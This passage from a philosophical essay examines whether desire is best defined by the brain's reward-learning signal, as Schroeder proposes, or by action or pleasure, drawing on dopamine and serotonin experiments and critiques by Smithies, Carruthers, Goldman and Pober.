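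Even with a second signal, something must determine which system a representation feeds. In Schroeder's account, the orbitofrontal cortex does this by classing representations as rewarding or punishing. The dividing line then depends on how the brain is organized, so adding a constant to every reward value does not move it.

The other remedy is to keep a single signal and give the zero point a meaning. Reinforcement learning researchers who call an outcome with a positive number a reward and one with a negative number a punishment already treat zero as a dividing line, though they need not say what fixes it. One candidate is the average. For situations that do not divide into separate trials, Daw and colleagues subtract the long-run average reward, r̄, from each reward received:

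δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

This would not distinguish Ruth from Dan. If the weekly songs were their only source of reward and each song took up one time step, r̄ would be 0.5 for her and −0.5 for him, and approval would again be +0.5 for both. The average also changes with a person's circumstances, so a man who usually gets a reward of 3 would count as averse to a reward of 2, even if he had longed for it a year earlier.

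Indifference is a better candidate. Pallies uses it as the baseline for well-being, arguing that a satisfied aversion leaves a person no better off than if he had never cared. If reward works the same way, a fact to which Ruth is indifferent contributes 0. To test this, an experimenter could keep Ruth and Dan from ever finding out what Tom thought, so that neither of them represents approval or a shrug. Ruth's error would be 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so she would be disappointed, and Dan's would be 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, so he would be relieved. This seems realistic, since people who dread a test result are often happy to leave the envelope unopened, while people who hope for good news open it right away. The test would fail if Dan took Tom's silence as a sign that Tom hadn't liked the song.

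This version can explain without a second signal why relief and delight feel different. Relief would be a positive error that follows a bad expectation, and delight would be one that follows a good or neutral expectation. We therefore cannot tell from the feelings alone which remedy is right.

Ainslie (2009), in *Pleasure and Aversion*, rejects the basic division between rewards and aversions. He starts from the observation that punishment must strengthen something, because people attend to a painful experience, remember it and go over it afterwards. If a punishment signal only weakened whatever connections had just been active, it would be hard to see why a burn is so memorable. Ainslie proposes that pain and panic compete with everything else for a person's attention on a single scale of reward, and that attending to them brings a very brief reward at a greater cost later. They win because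 the value of a delayed reward falls along a steep curve:

present value = value if immediate / (1 + k × delay)

If k is 1 per second, a reward of 1 now is worth 1, while a reward of 3 in five seconds is worth only 0.5. Five seconds earlier, the larger reward was worth more, at about 0.27 compared with 0.17 for the smaller one. Someone could therefore resolve not to dwell on a toothache, then dwell on it as soon as it throbs.

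Ainslie defines a reward as whatever makes the process before it more likely to recur, which is close to Schroeder's technical sense. If pain rewards attention in this sense, the reward theory seems to imply that people desire pain. A separate punishment signal that weakens actions but strengthens memory would avoid this implication and still explain why a burn is memorable. However, such a signal would be more complicated than the simple opposite of a reward signal.

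### Looking for the punishment signal

Schroeder admitted in 2004 that nobody had found a punishment centre in the brain on evidence as strong as that for the reward centre. His leading candidate was the dorsal raphe nucleus, high in the brainstem, which together with related clusters nearby contains almost all of the brain's serotonin-releasing cells. He thought there must be a punishment centre somewhere, because the orbitofrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens produce information about punishments as well as rewards. Vlaovic agrees, finding it implausible that the brain would leave this information unused. But a brain with only one signal could also use it, by subtracting the punishment from the reward received, as the rain subtracted 0.4 from Ruth's reward.

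Daw and colleagues give a better reason to expect a second signal. Dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to signal a negative error by firing less. In Schultz's monkeys, the average response to juice was more than twice as large as the largest possible decrease in firing. In 2002 there was also no evidence that other parts of the brain could detect pauses in dopamine firing.

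The case for serotonin came mainly from experiments with drugs. Daw and colleagues report that drugs which boost serotonin tend to suppress behaviour that dopamine promotes, such as feeding and working for rewards, while blocking serotonin has the opposite effect. They also cite behavioural evidence for a single aversive system. A signal that an animal has learned to associate with the absence of an expected reward can block it from learning that another stimulus predicts a shock, much as the light blocked learning about the sound. This supports an aversive system but blurs the line between desire and aversion, because missing a reward seems to act on the same system as a shock.

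Daw and colleagues only speculated that short bursts of serotonin signal errors in predicting punishment. They acknowledged that serotonin neurons did not obviously respond to the kinds of events that ought to matter. Later experiments found mixed responses. Schweimer and Ungless (2010), in *Phasic responses in dorsal raphe serotonin neurons to noxious stimuli*, shocked the feet of anaesthetized rats. The shocks briefly excited most of the serotonin neurons that fire at regular intervals and inhibited most of those that fire in bursts. This shows that some serotonin neurons respond to harmful events, but not that they signal errors, because the experiment did not compare expected shocks with unexpected ones.

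*Serotonin's many meanings elude simple theories* describes an experiment on awake mice by Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015). They used light to identify serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus and trained the mice to associate different odours with water, a punishment (bitter quinine or a puff of air to the face) or nothing. Most of the neurons fired briefly in response to the punishments, as Schroeder's proposal would predict. But some also fired at odours that predicted water, and many changed their background firing rate over several minutes depending on whether the mice were getting a run of rewards or punishments. These slow changes are closer to another suggestion by Daw and colleagues, that the background level of serotonin represents the average reward.

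Researchers at Columbia observed serotonin neurons in mice across a wide range of behaviour. According to Columbia Psychiatry's *Study Shows Brain’s ‘Pleasure Chemical’ Triggered by Pain Too*, many of the neurons responded to intense experiences, whether pleasurable or stressful. Such neurons might signal that something important is happening, but their activity alone could not determine whether a representation becomes a desire or an aversion.

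Some dopamine neurons also respond to pain and other unpleasant events. Leonard Katz, who reviewed Schroeder's 2004 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons do so, at least when there seems to be some chance of controlling the event. He cites a paper by Simona Cabib and Stefano Puglisi-Allegra but does not say which animals the figure comes from, so readers should treat it with caution. Katz concludes that dopamine represents opportunities and challenges for action more than an increase in what the animal ultimately desires.

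If pain itself contributes to the dopamine signal, and that signal is the reward signal, Schroeder's definition would imply that the animal desires the pain. His theory could avoid this in two ways. The dopamine neurons active during pain may be responding to the prospect of escape, which is better than what the animal would otherwise expect. Or they may be a separate group with its own effect on learning, as in fruit flies, which have different dopamine neurons for rewards and punishments. In that case, the punishment signal would come from the same part of the midbrain where Schroeder located the reward signal.

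## The case for defining desire by learning rather than action or pleasure

If Juan's desire is a connection in his brain that he cannot observe, then hardly anyone who uses the word "desire" knows what it refers to. People wanted things, and talked about wanting them, long before anyone had heard of a learning signal. Schroeder's answer is that the word names something whose nature scientists had to discover. His main argument has three premises:

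1. "Desire" names whatever underlies the familiar effects of desires, which are acting to get things, feeling pleased or displeased, and learning from rewards.
2. In human beings, the reward system underlies these effects.
3. What is essential to a reward system is the learning signal it produces.

He concludes that desires are states of the reward system.

### Desire as a natural kind

The first premise treats desire as a natural kind, a class of things with a shared underlying nature that explains the features by which people recognize them. Water is the standard example. People knew it as the clear liquid in rivers and rain long before chemists found that it is H2O. If explorers found a clear, drinkable liquid with some other composition, chemists would say it was not water. Katz notes that Schroeder assumes in his book (pp. 6–8) that everyday words may refer to kinds like this. If "desire"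 is such a word, then acting and feeling pleased help people recognize a desire, just as being clear and wet helps them recognize water, but something could be a desire without them.

Some words work differently. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, which share a name because they look alike. Poisons have even less in common, since anything that harms the body in small amounts is a poison, whatever its chemistry. If desire is like jade, researchers will find several kinds of state where Schroeder expects one. If it is like poison, any state that does what desires do is a desire, however it works internally.

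People go on attributing desires when some of the usual effects are missing, which is one reason to think that desire is not like poison. Schroeder's example is minor depression. If a depressed man gets little pleasure from his daughter's visits, most people would not conclude that he has stopped caring whether she comes. This suggests that his desire is not the pleasure itself, but it does not show that a single hidden state lies behind the pleasure. People may think he cares because he still phones her to arrange the next visit.

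The second premise is that the brain's reward system is the causal origin of both action and feeling, as the publisher's description of Schroeder's book puts it. In Schroeder's model, the dopamine signal reaches the striatum, where it helps select the person's current actions and, over time, form habits. The signal normally also causes pleasure by reaching the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that Schroeder calls the seat of pleasure.

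Katz accepts the first half of this model as a good approximation but doubts the half about pleasure. He cites a 2003 study of people with damage to the cingulate cortex. Their emotions had become unstable, and some had more good and bad feelings than before, whereas one would expect them to feel less if the cingulate cortex were the seat of pleasure. Katz adds that neuroscientists such as Kent Berridge and Bernard Balleine sometimes place pleasure causally before reinforcement. If the mouse's enjoyment of the cheese causes its learning signal, then pleasure is as good a candidate as the reward system for what underlies the rest.

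Katz also complains that Schroeder does not discuss pleasures that people fully expect. When a man gets into his nightly hot bath, the prediction error should be close to zero. If the error caused his pleasure, the bath would have stopped being pleasant long ago. Familiar pleasures fade somewhat, but they rarely disappear. The reward system might cause this pleasure in some other way, but then the learning signal would not cause all three familiar effects.

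### Two senses of "reward"

Katz's best-known objection is that Schroeder switches between the technical sense of "reward" and the ordinary one, in which a reward is deserved or knowingly worked for. According to Katz, the *Oxford English Dictionary* records no technical use of the word before twentieth-century behaviourism.

Katz reconstructs the argument on pages 67–70 of the book as follows: learning theory reveals the nature of reward, and a reward consists in being given something one desires, so learning theory will also reveal the nature of desire. The first premise uses "reward" in its technical sense and the second uses it in its ordinary sense, so the conclusion follows only if the two senses refer to the same thing.

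Schroeder thinks common sense already recognizes that rewards can change behaviour automatically, without foresight or awareness. Katz replies that people think rewards work through conscious expectations. For example, a boy who gets five pounds for washing the car will wash it again because he expects another five pounds. Katz seems right about the boy, but training a puppy with biscuits is closer to the automatic change Schroeder describes.

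The three-premise argument can be made without the ordinary sense of "reward", in which a reward is something one wants. If we replace "reward system" with "reinforcement system" throughout, the second premise is still a substantial claim about what causes action and pleasure. But the third premise becomes rather empty, because a reinforcement system reinforces by definition. The same dopamine signal also helps to select actions. If neuroscientists had named the system the action-selection system, a parallel argument would have led to the conclusion that selecting actions is the essence of desire.

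So the system's name does not show which of its effects is essential. Schroeder also leaves the exact nature of the learning signal to mathematical theories that are still developing, so the third premise partly depends on how those theories turn out. To justify choosing learning over action and pleasure, he needs cases in which desire and learning occur together without action or pleasure.

### The man who turns on radios

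According to Behme, Schroeder calls the view that desire is motivation the Standard Theory. Smithies gives a typical version in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, in which to desire that P is to be disposed to act in ways that one believes will make P more likely. Schroeder's main objection is that habits and intentions also motivate action. A woman driving to the beach on her day off may turn towards the office out of habit, although she has no desire to go there.

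An action theorist can deal with most habits by pointing out how inflexible they are. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft about motivation, explains that a habit leads straight from a cue to a familiar movement, and that people can usually stop it without distress, as when they break off partway through reciting the alphabet. An addict who cannot inject a drug will snort it, and may become very upset if he cannot do that either, because he is seeking the drug, whatever movements it takes to get it. Intentions are harder to exclude, because someone who intends to see a dentist will adapt her plans just as flexibly as someone who longs to.

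Warren Quinn (1993) imagined a man who, whenever he sees that a radio is off, tries to turn it on, other things being equal. He does not do this to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn argued that the man's state may explain why he turns on a particular radio, but gives him no reason to, even when he would lose nothing by it.

Smithies uses this to argue against the action theory. He assumes that every intrinsic desire gives a person some reason to act on it, though stronger reasons may outweigh it. The radio man has no reason to turn on radios, so he has no intrinsic desire to do so. He also doesn't turn them on to get something else he wants. He is therefore motivated to turn on radios without desiring to. Smithies acknowledges that his assumption is controversial and lists Thomas Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit among the philosophers who reject it. An action theorist can also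 reject it and say that the man has a pointless desire to turn on radios.

The reward theory can explain, without mentioning reasons, why the radio man lacks a desire. Nothing in Quinn's description connects a radio's being on to a learning signal, so the man could keep turning on radios without learning anything from it.

Suppose instead that representing a radio as being on adds 1 to the man's reward, regardless of what the radio leads to. In an unfamiliar flat he tries the kitchen, where he expects a reward of 0.2. He finds a radio there and turns it on, so the prediction error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of trying the kitchen rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Over the months he becomes very good at finding radios, but he still feels nothing when one comes on or when he thinks of turning one on. By Schroeder's definition, he now has an intrinsic desire for radios to be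 on.

If the original man had no reason to turn on radios, it is hard to see how merely becoming more efficient at it could have given the altered man one. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that desires give us reasons only insofar as they are dispositions to feel attraction or aversion, and the altered man has no such disposition.

Schroeder could accept that the man desires radios to be on and deny that every desire gives a reason, but an action theorist could give the same reply to Quinn's original case. Or he could say that the altered case is misleading because it leaves out what the signal normally does in a human brain. A real person with this connection would look around each new room for a radio, feel slightly pleased when one came on, and be disappointed by a flat battery. Such a man does seem to want radios to be on. Unfortunately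 for Schroeder, the pleasure and disappointment probably do more to persuade us of this than the fact that he tries the kitchen first. So although the reward theory can handle the original case, it can handle the altered one only by accepting that a man could desire something that means nothing to him.

A similar problem arises with pain. David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels like ours but has very different causes and effects. In Smithies's version, the pain of a burn moves the man to keep his hand over the flame. Surely he wants the pain to stop, yet the action theory implies that he wants it to continue. The reward theory's verdict depends on how the pain affects his learning. If each burn weakens the connections that led to it, the theory correctly implies that he is averse to the pain. If each burn instead makes him more likely to go back to the flame, the theory implies that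 he desires the pain, which is no easier to believe than the action theory's verdict.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson (1994) argued against the action theory by imagining creatures that have desires but cannot act. His Weather Watchers are intelligent beings rooted to the surface of their planet and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and desires, but their bodies do not allow any behaviour, and they are not even disposed to behave. If such a creature can hope for sunshine, desire does not require a disposition to act.

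An action theorist might reply that a Weather Watcher would walk out of the shade if it had legs. But nothing in a Weather Watcher connects its hopes to movements, so legs alone would not make it walk. It would also need a different nervous system, and the disposition to walk would then belong to the altered creature, not the original.

According to the reward theory, a Weather Watcher could have a desire even though it performs no actions that a learning signal could strengthen. The experiment with rats and tones showed that dopamine can also change how an animal perceives. Suppose a Weather Watcher notices a shift in the wind, expects the clouds to part, and then sees the sun. If seeing the sun strengthened the connections behind that expectation, the creature would get better at forecasting, and it would desire sunshine in Schroeder's sense.

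Strawson's description does not mention learning, though. Suppose the connections in the Weather Watchers' brains are all fixed and nothing in them produces a learning signal. They still delight in sunshine and dread storms, but the reward theory now implies that they desire nothing. Anyone who thinks the original Weather Watchers had desires will probably think these do too.

If desire is a natural kind, Schroeder can answer that intuitions about imaginary creatures do not count for much. Just as the liquid that looked like water was not water, what the fixed Weather Watchers have may only look like desire. But an action theorist could say the same about Strawson's original creatures. She could hold that research has found desires to be states that control action, and that the Weather Watchers merely have something similar. Schroeder therefore cannot easily use the example against her while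 dismissing it as evidence against his own theory. Experiments on real people and animals would be better evidence, and his case against the pleasure theory relies mainly on these.

### Three thousand presses

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, studied five volunteers who had a history of injecting heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection into a muscle by pressing a lever 3,000 times. A light came on briefly after every 100 presses. After the last press, it stayed on for 15 minutes and the volunteer received the injection, which contained either a placebo or one of four doses of morphine. Each dose was available for a week. The experimenters also measured how much the volunteers liked the drug, whether they could detect and identify it, and how they scored on a questionnaire scale for the effects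 of morphine-like drugs.

| Content of the injection | Did the volunteers keep pressing? | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | No | Used for comparison |
| 3.75 mg of morphine | Four of the five | No difference from placebo |
| 7.5 or 15 mg | All five | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | All five | They liked it and identified it as "dope" |

At the lowest dose, four people did a lot of work for an injection whose effects they could not distinguish from a placebo's. Habit and the flashing light cannot fully explain this, since both were also present in the placebo week, when the volunteers did not keep pressing. Lamb and colleagues concluded that a drug can reinforce drug taking independently of how it feels, and that this is a problem for theories that say euphoria causes the reinforcement.

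With only five volunteers, the experiment could easily have missed a slight pleasure at the lowest dose. That dose also appears to have a weak effect. In a later experiment, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster's *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, people could work for either morphine or money. Raising the payment to $2 made participants work less for the lowest dose that had previously kept them working, but not for the highest dose. A dose this weak might produce a pleasure too faint for a questionnaire to detect.

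Even if the volunteers felt no pleasure at all, the experiment does not obviously support the reward theory of *desire*, which requires a representation to contribute to the learning signal. Morphine acts on the brain chemically, so it may strengthen lever pressing without the volunteers representing anything as having happened, much as the electrode did in the rats that heard tones. In that case the experiment shows reinforcement without pleasure, but not desire without pleasure. One could reply that people who press a lever 3,000 times for an injection must want it, but this infers the desire from the action, as an action theorist would.

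### Eating without liking

Rats will eat when an experimenter applies an electric current to the lateral hypothalamus. One explanation is that the current makes food taste better. *Ventral pallidal regulation of motivated behaviors and reinforcement* explains that mammals of many species innately stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used these reactions to test the explanation in 1991, measuring how much the rats ate and how the current affected their reactions to sugar and to bitter quinine.

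According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a later review, the current made the rats eat more than four times as much food but did not increase their positive reactions to sugar. If anything, the rats showed more signs of disgust at the sweet taste.

Berridge went on to separate what he calls "wanting" from "liking" in other ways, which Smithies summarizes. Rats with extra dopamine run faster towards sugary food but do not lick their lips more often when they eat it. Rats with very little dopamine may starve unless someone feeds them, yet they react to sugar with the usual signs of pleasure. *Liking versus Wanting* also describes some evidence from people. In old experiments, patients could press a button to stimulate an area near their striatum. They pressed it almost continually, sometimes neglecting everything else, but showed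 few signs of enjoyment. They mostly reported an urge to press again.

These findings count against a theory on which wanting food is just being disposed to enjoy eating it. They support Schroeder's theory less than they seem to, because researchers measure "wanting" by how hard an animal works or how much it eats. Berridge and Valenstein separated pleasure from action, but they did not show that the rats were learning anything, and an action theorist would have predicted the same result. Berridge thinks that dopamine makes things attractive rather than teaching the animal about them, a view known as the incentive salience theory.

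The results also challenge the second premise of Schroeder's argument. If extra dopamine makes rats run faster without giving them more pleasure, then the dopamine signal probably does not cause both action and pleasure. The review of the ventral pallidum attributes liking to the brain's own opioids and related chemicals, and wanting to dopamine. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a more recent review, describes the circuits for wanting and liking as overlapping but distinct. A defender could define the reward system broadly enough to include both, but a system with separate mechanisms for action and pleasure looks less like a single kind, such as water, than like jade, which is two different minerals under one name.

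### Pleasure in what one imagines

Both experiments were about the pleasure of *getting* something. Katz points out that the better hedonic theorists, such as Moritz Schlick, explained action by the pleasure people take now in a future prospect. Smithies, who has worked this idea out in detail, holds that to desire that P is to feel, or at least be disposed to feel, pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines that P, or displeasure when one imagines that not-P. The stronger the desire, the more pleasure one is disposed to feel.

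Smithies links desire to pleasure in imagining its satisfaction, rather than in believing that it will be satisfied, because of his example of Charlotte. She would like to watch a game of bossaball, an obscure sport that she once enjoyed. The uncertainty about whether she will ever get the chance appeals to her, and she would lose interest if she believed either that she would or that she never would. She therefore has no disposition to be pleased when she believes that her desire will be satisfied. But while she is unsure, she feels pleasure in imagining the game, which on Smithies's account is enough for her to desire to watch it.

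The pleasure must be directed at the imagined situation, not merely caused by imagining it. If a quirk in someone's brain made his toes tingle pleasantly whenever he imagined rain, that would not make him want it to rain. Smithies does not explain in simpler terms what makes something a pleasure in the rain rather than in the toes. The reward theory had a similar difficulty explaining what it means for a representation to contribute directly to the learning signal, though there we could at least calculate the difference.

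This theory is compatible with Berridge's results. Smithies thinks that the rats with extra dopamine probably took no pleasure in the prospect of food that they then found disgusting. If so, they were motivated to eat it but did not desire it, and were in the same position as Quinn's radio man. Smithies could say the same about the rats that received the electric current. His explanation is hard to test because nobody has measured whether a rat enjoys the thought of its next meal.

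The morphine experiment is more awkward for Smithies. The volunteers may well have enjoyed imagining the injection, but it is unclear why they would have enjoyed it more in a week of low doses than in a week of placebo if the two felt the same. Smithies could say that they did not desire the low dose, or that morphine made the thought of the injection more pleasant without their being aware of how. The second reply seems more natural, but it makes unconscious learning an important cause of the pleasure that is supposed to constitute the desire.

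Smithies's theory explains how people know what they want better than Schroeder's reward theory does. A woman can find out whether she wants another glass of wine by imagining having one and noticing how she feels. She does not have to watch her own behaviour or work out what would explain it. If the reward theory is right, Juan might need an experiment to learn whether he wants smiles or approval. People can usually find out what they want more easily than that, though they are sometimes wrong, as Schroeder's theory allows.

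The theory has implausible consequences of its own. A man may love to daydream about leaving his family and living alone in the woods. Smithies says that he has some desire to do this, but a much stronger desire not to abandon his family. That seems right if imagining the loss of his family hurts him more than imagining the woods pleases him. But the point of a daydream is often to leave out the loss, and if he enjoys the daydream every evening, he might seldom imagine the loss at all. Smithies also says that an animal that can feel pleasure but cannot imagine how things might be different has likes and dislikes but no desires. The theory also implies that someone who does his duty because he believes it is right, but takes no pleasure in the thought of it, does not want to do it.

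Smithies would say that the depressed father still has a disposition to feel pleasure, which depression only masks, just as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile. Schroeder had objected that the difference between masking a disposition and removing it is hard to explain. Smithies agrees but thinks, perhaps rightly, that everyone who appeals to dispositions has this problem. Schroeder's own theory avoids it only if the connection in the father's brain is intact but its effects on pleasure are impaired, and we can't tell from the example whether that is so.

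### Pleasure as information about value

Carruthers also explains desire in terms of pleasure in *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*. He holds that pleasure and displeasure are representations that carry information about adaptive value, roughly how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction, without representing it as adaptive value. When a person deciding what to do imagines an option, the brain's evaluative networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of the representation of that option. On this view, a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it.

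Unlike Smithies, Carruthers thinks that pleasure can be unconscious. His example is the signal that the gut sends to deeper regions of the brain after someone eats sugar or fat. This view weakens one of Schroeder's arguments, that reward cannot consist in pleasure because pleasure is always conscious and reinforcement often happens without awareness. It also offers a simple explanation of the morphine experiment: the lowest dose gave the volunteers a pleasure they did not notice and could not report.

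The explanation may be too simple. If pleasure can be unconscious, and one of its functions is to guide learning about what is good, it is hard to say how an unconscious pleasure differs from a learning signal. The two theories still differ in principle, because Carruthers holds that a desire represents an option's value and can therefore be correct or incorrect, like a belief, while Schroeder holds that the altered radio man's desire does not represent radios as good in any way. But we would need an independent test for unconscious pleasure to know which of them had described the volunteers correctly.

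Not everyone agrees that pleasure represents value. Barlassina (2020) argues in *Beyond good and bad* that an experience is pleasant because it commands the person who has it to get more of it. Carruthers raises a problem for a similar idea, that enjoying something is wanting it to continue. People often enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting the finishing to continue or wanting to start another job.

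Carruthers also thinks it unclear what it would be to desire something that one already has and knows one has. On the reward theory, though, Marta still desires to be at her sister's table while she is sitting there, because representing herself as being there still contributes to the reward she receives. Ordinary speech seems to support Schroeder. If someone phoned to offer Marta a ticket to a concert that evening, she could naturally say that she wanted to be where she was.

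*Liking versus Wanting* proposes that the wantings in Berridge's cases of "wanting" without "liking" are goals or intentions, which need not involve any pleasure in the prospect. The author describes playing one more round of solitaire after deciding to stop, without enjoying it or expecting to enjoy it. The draft suggests that part of the brain's reward machinery can set up a goal directly, and that a frustrated addict's distress comes from failing to reach it. It refers readers to an overlapping paper by Richard Holton and Berridge. If the proposal is right, the four-fold increase in eating does not show that the rats desired food without pleasure, because an intention is not a desire. Schroeder used the same distinction against the action theory, so he can hardly object to it here.

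### Desire as a cluster

In *What desires are, and are not* (2017), Alan Goldman argues that desire is a cluster concept and that it is a mistake to search for its one essential feature. Other philosophers have tended to pick out one aspect of desire, such as thinking of something as a reason, having certain feelings, or being disposed to act. Wittgenstein's example of the word "game" shows how a cluster concept can work. Most games have rules, players and a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall is playing a game without a winner. Goldman similarly lists several criteria that together are sufficient for a typical desire, although no single one is necessary or sufficient.

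Goldman's view can explain why the examples are so hard to agree on. Marta has all the marks of wanting to see her sister. The radio man has the motivation without the feelings, and the Weather Watchers have the reverse, so both cases are unclear. On this view, there need be no hidden fact that settles whether they have desires.

Goldman claims that Arpaly and Schroeder's account provides neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for desire, and that it explains less than his own. The cases of the Weather Watchers with fixed connections and the altered radio man support the first claim fairly well. The second claim is less convincing, because a reward system that causes acting, feeling and learning would explain why they so often go together, which Goldman's list of criteria does not.

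Medicine has examples of both patterns. Doctors first identified AIDS as a set of infections and other symptoms that tended to occur together, then discovered the virus that causes it, and now test for the virus to diagnose people without symptoms. Irritable bowel syndrome also began as a set of symptoms, but nobody has found a single cause, and doctors still diagnose it by the symptoms. Schroeder thinks desire is like AIDS in having a single underlying cause. Goldman replies that psychology could keep the concept of desire even if desire could not be reduced to such a cause. There is evidence that dopamine drives animals towards food while opioids make them enjoy it. This favours Goldman, unless learning depends on a signal that also explains both the drive and the enjoyment.

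## Reward received or reward expected

The learning signal compares the reward a creature receives with the reward it expected, and a theory that defines desire by this signal could tie desire to either one. Arpaly and Schroeder tie it to received reward, so on their view Juan wants his partner's approval because perceiving it adds to the reward he receives. Pober holds instead that to desire P is for one's reward system to expect that P will be rewarding.

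Pober describes the reward system as continuously running two computations, which he calls streams. The expected reward stream estimates reward in the near future. It starts from what the creature perceives or thinks, looks up the stored reward values for things of that kind, and adjusts for how likely the creature is to get those things. The received reward stream estimates reward in the present and also uses information from inside the body.

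On Pober's theory, a standing desire for P is an arrangement that links P to at least one predictive cue. A monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to a light because the light indicates juice. Cues were a problem for the original definition because they produce learning signals even though nobody desires them. Pober counts the response to the cue as part of the desire, but the monkey still desires the juice, not the light.

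The word "expect" is ambiguous. Suppose a prisoner longs to go home, which would be worth 1 to him, but has only a one in ten chance of parole. His expected reward is 0.1. If the chance rises to nine in ten, his expected reward rises to 0.9, but he doesn't want to go home nine times as much as before. So the revised theory must be that his reward system expects being at home to be rewarding if it happens, however likely that is. The value function in reinforcement learning combines value with probability, but Pober, following Schultz, takes the brain to represent reward value and uncertainty separately.

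### Frog legs and a candy bar

Pober introduces his theory with two cases. Marge has never tasted frog legs, believes she will hate them and finds the thought of them disgusting. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them and orders them whenever she can from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

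Suppose Marge's reward system assigns the frog legs an expected reward of 0, but she receives 0.8. Suppose also that Homer's assigns the bar an expected reward of 0.8, but he receives 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each expected reward then moves halfway towards the reward received.

| | Expected | Received | Error | Expected next time | Original theory | Revised theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
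| Marge | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.4 | She wanted frog legs all along | She begins to want them once she has tasted them |
| Homer | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.4 | He did not want the bar | He wanted it, and now wants it less |

Pober infers what the original theory implies from whether each error is positive or negative. This is a shortcut, because the theory requires only a contribution to the learning signal. If the bar had brought Homer a reward of 0.3, the error would have been −0.5, but he would still have had a weak desire for the bar. The result in the table depends on Pober's assumption that Homer gets no reward from the bar.

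Pober thinks both of the original theory's verdicts are quite wrong, but he doesn't think they refute it, because Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge and Homer misjudge what they desire. On this reply, Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer wanted a certain taste experience and falsely believed that the bar would still give it to him. Schroeder had already said in 2004 (p. 98) that finding desires where nobody thought there were any is no great innovation.

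This explanation works better for Marge than for Homer. She has presumably eaten chicken and liked it, so she would recognize the desire, and her host could test it by serving quail. But Homer's bar probably tastes much as it always did, so if he wanted that taste, he got it and it brought him no reward. One would have to reply that he wanted the experience the taste used to give him, but that sounds more like wanting enjoyment than wanting a flavour, and the same kind of reply could explain away any disappointment.

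Ordinary speech doesn't settle whether desire depends on the reward received or the reward expected. Homer would probably say that he wanted the bar but it wasn't very nice. But someone who has spent ten years becoming a lawyer, and finds that she doesn't enjoy the work, might well say that she only thought she wanted to be one. Pober says that his theory does not depend on intuitions about such cases.

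Marge and Homer also have different kinds of expectation, which Arpaly and Schroeder call intellectual and visceral. Marge has a belief about frog legs, whereas Homer's expectation shows in his watering mouth. For Pober, only the reward system's predictions count as desires, and the watering mouth is a sign of such a prediction. If a friend convinced Marge that frog legs were delicious, she still would not desire them unless her reward system's prediction changed too. Pober says that her reward system predicted no reward before the dinner. Her disgust suggests that it may have predicted something bad, in which case she was averse to frog legs and one meal began to turn that aversion into a desire.

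After enough helpings, Marge's expected reward will be close to 0.8 and Homer's close to 0, and the two theories will agree about both people. The theories disagree only while the reward system's expectation differs from the reward the person would get. This happens with new things, changed tastes, and perhaps drugs.

It may also happen with things that people want but have never had. Khan wants the United States to abolish the death penalty, which it has never done in her experience. If the reward system stores values for kinds of things a creature has encountered, it isn't obvious where it would get a value for abolition. The original theory requires only that news of abolition would contribute to her reward if it came. Pober says that people who desire to do their duty will feel a bit better at signs that they are doing it, and he could say that Khan's reward system responds in the same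 way to a stay of execution or a favourable poll. But such signs can raise her expected reward only if her reward system already expects abolition to be rewarding. Perhaps it generalizes from smaller victories. Pober's theory needs an explanation of this kind, and he does not give one.

### The timing argument

Pober's main argument starts from a claim he shares with Arpaly and Schroeder, that desires are states of the reward system, and asks which states they are. It goes roughly like this:

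1. Occurrent desires cause people to act before they have what they desire.
2. The received reward stream responds to a thing only once the person has it.
3. So occurrent desires are activity in the expected reward stream, which responds earlier.
4. A standing desire belongs to the same stream as its occurrent counterpart.
5. So standing desires are states of the expected reward stream.

It is hard to deny that desires move people before they are satisfied, since Homer buys the bar before he tastes it. Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody can desire what they think is already the case, a principle that Lauria and Deonna list among the dogmas about desire. Pober doesn't need this principle, only that many desires cause action beforehand. Marta can still act on her desire while she is sitting at her sister's table, by turning down a concert.

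Arpaly and Schroeder could object that desires cause more than action. When Juan sees his partner smile, he takes pleasure in the smile and learns from it, and the received reward stream responds at the same moment. Pober treats action as the most typical effect of desire, which favours the stream that responds earlier.

The claim that received reward comes too late is true largely because Pober defines any activity that concerns future reward as part of the expected reward stream. The brain may not separate the two streams so neatly. In Schroeder's account, the orbitofrontal cortex takes what a person represents and classes it as rewarding. Suppose it does this both when Khan imagines abolition and when she hears that it has happened. Then the same connection is active at both times, and the timing doesn't establish that it belongs only to the expected reward stream.

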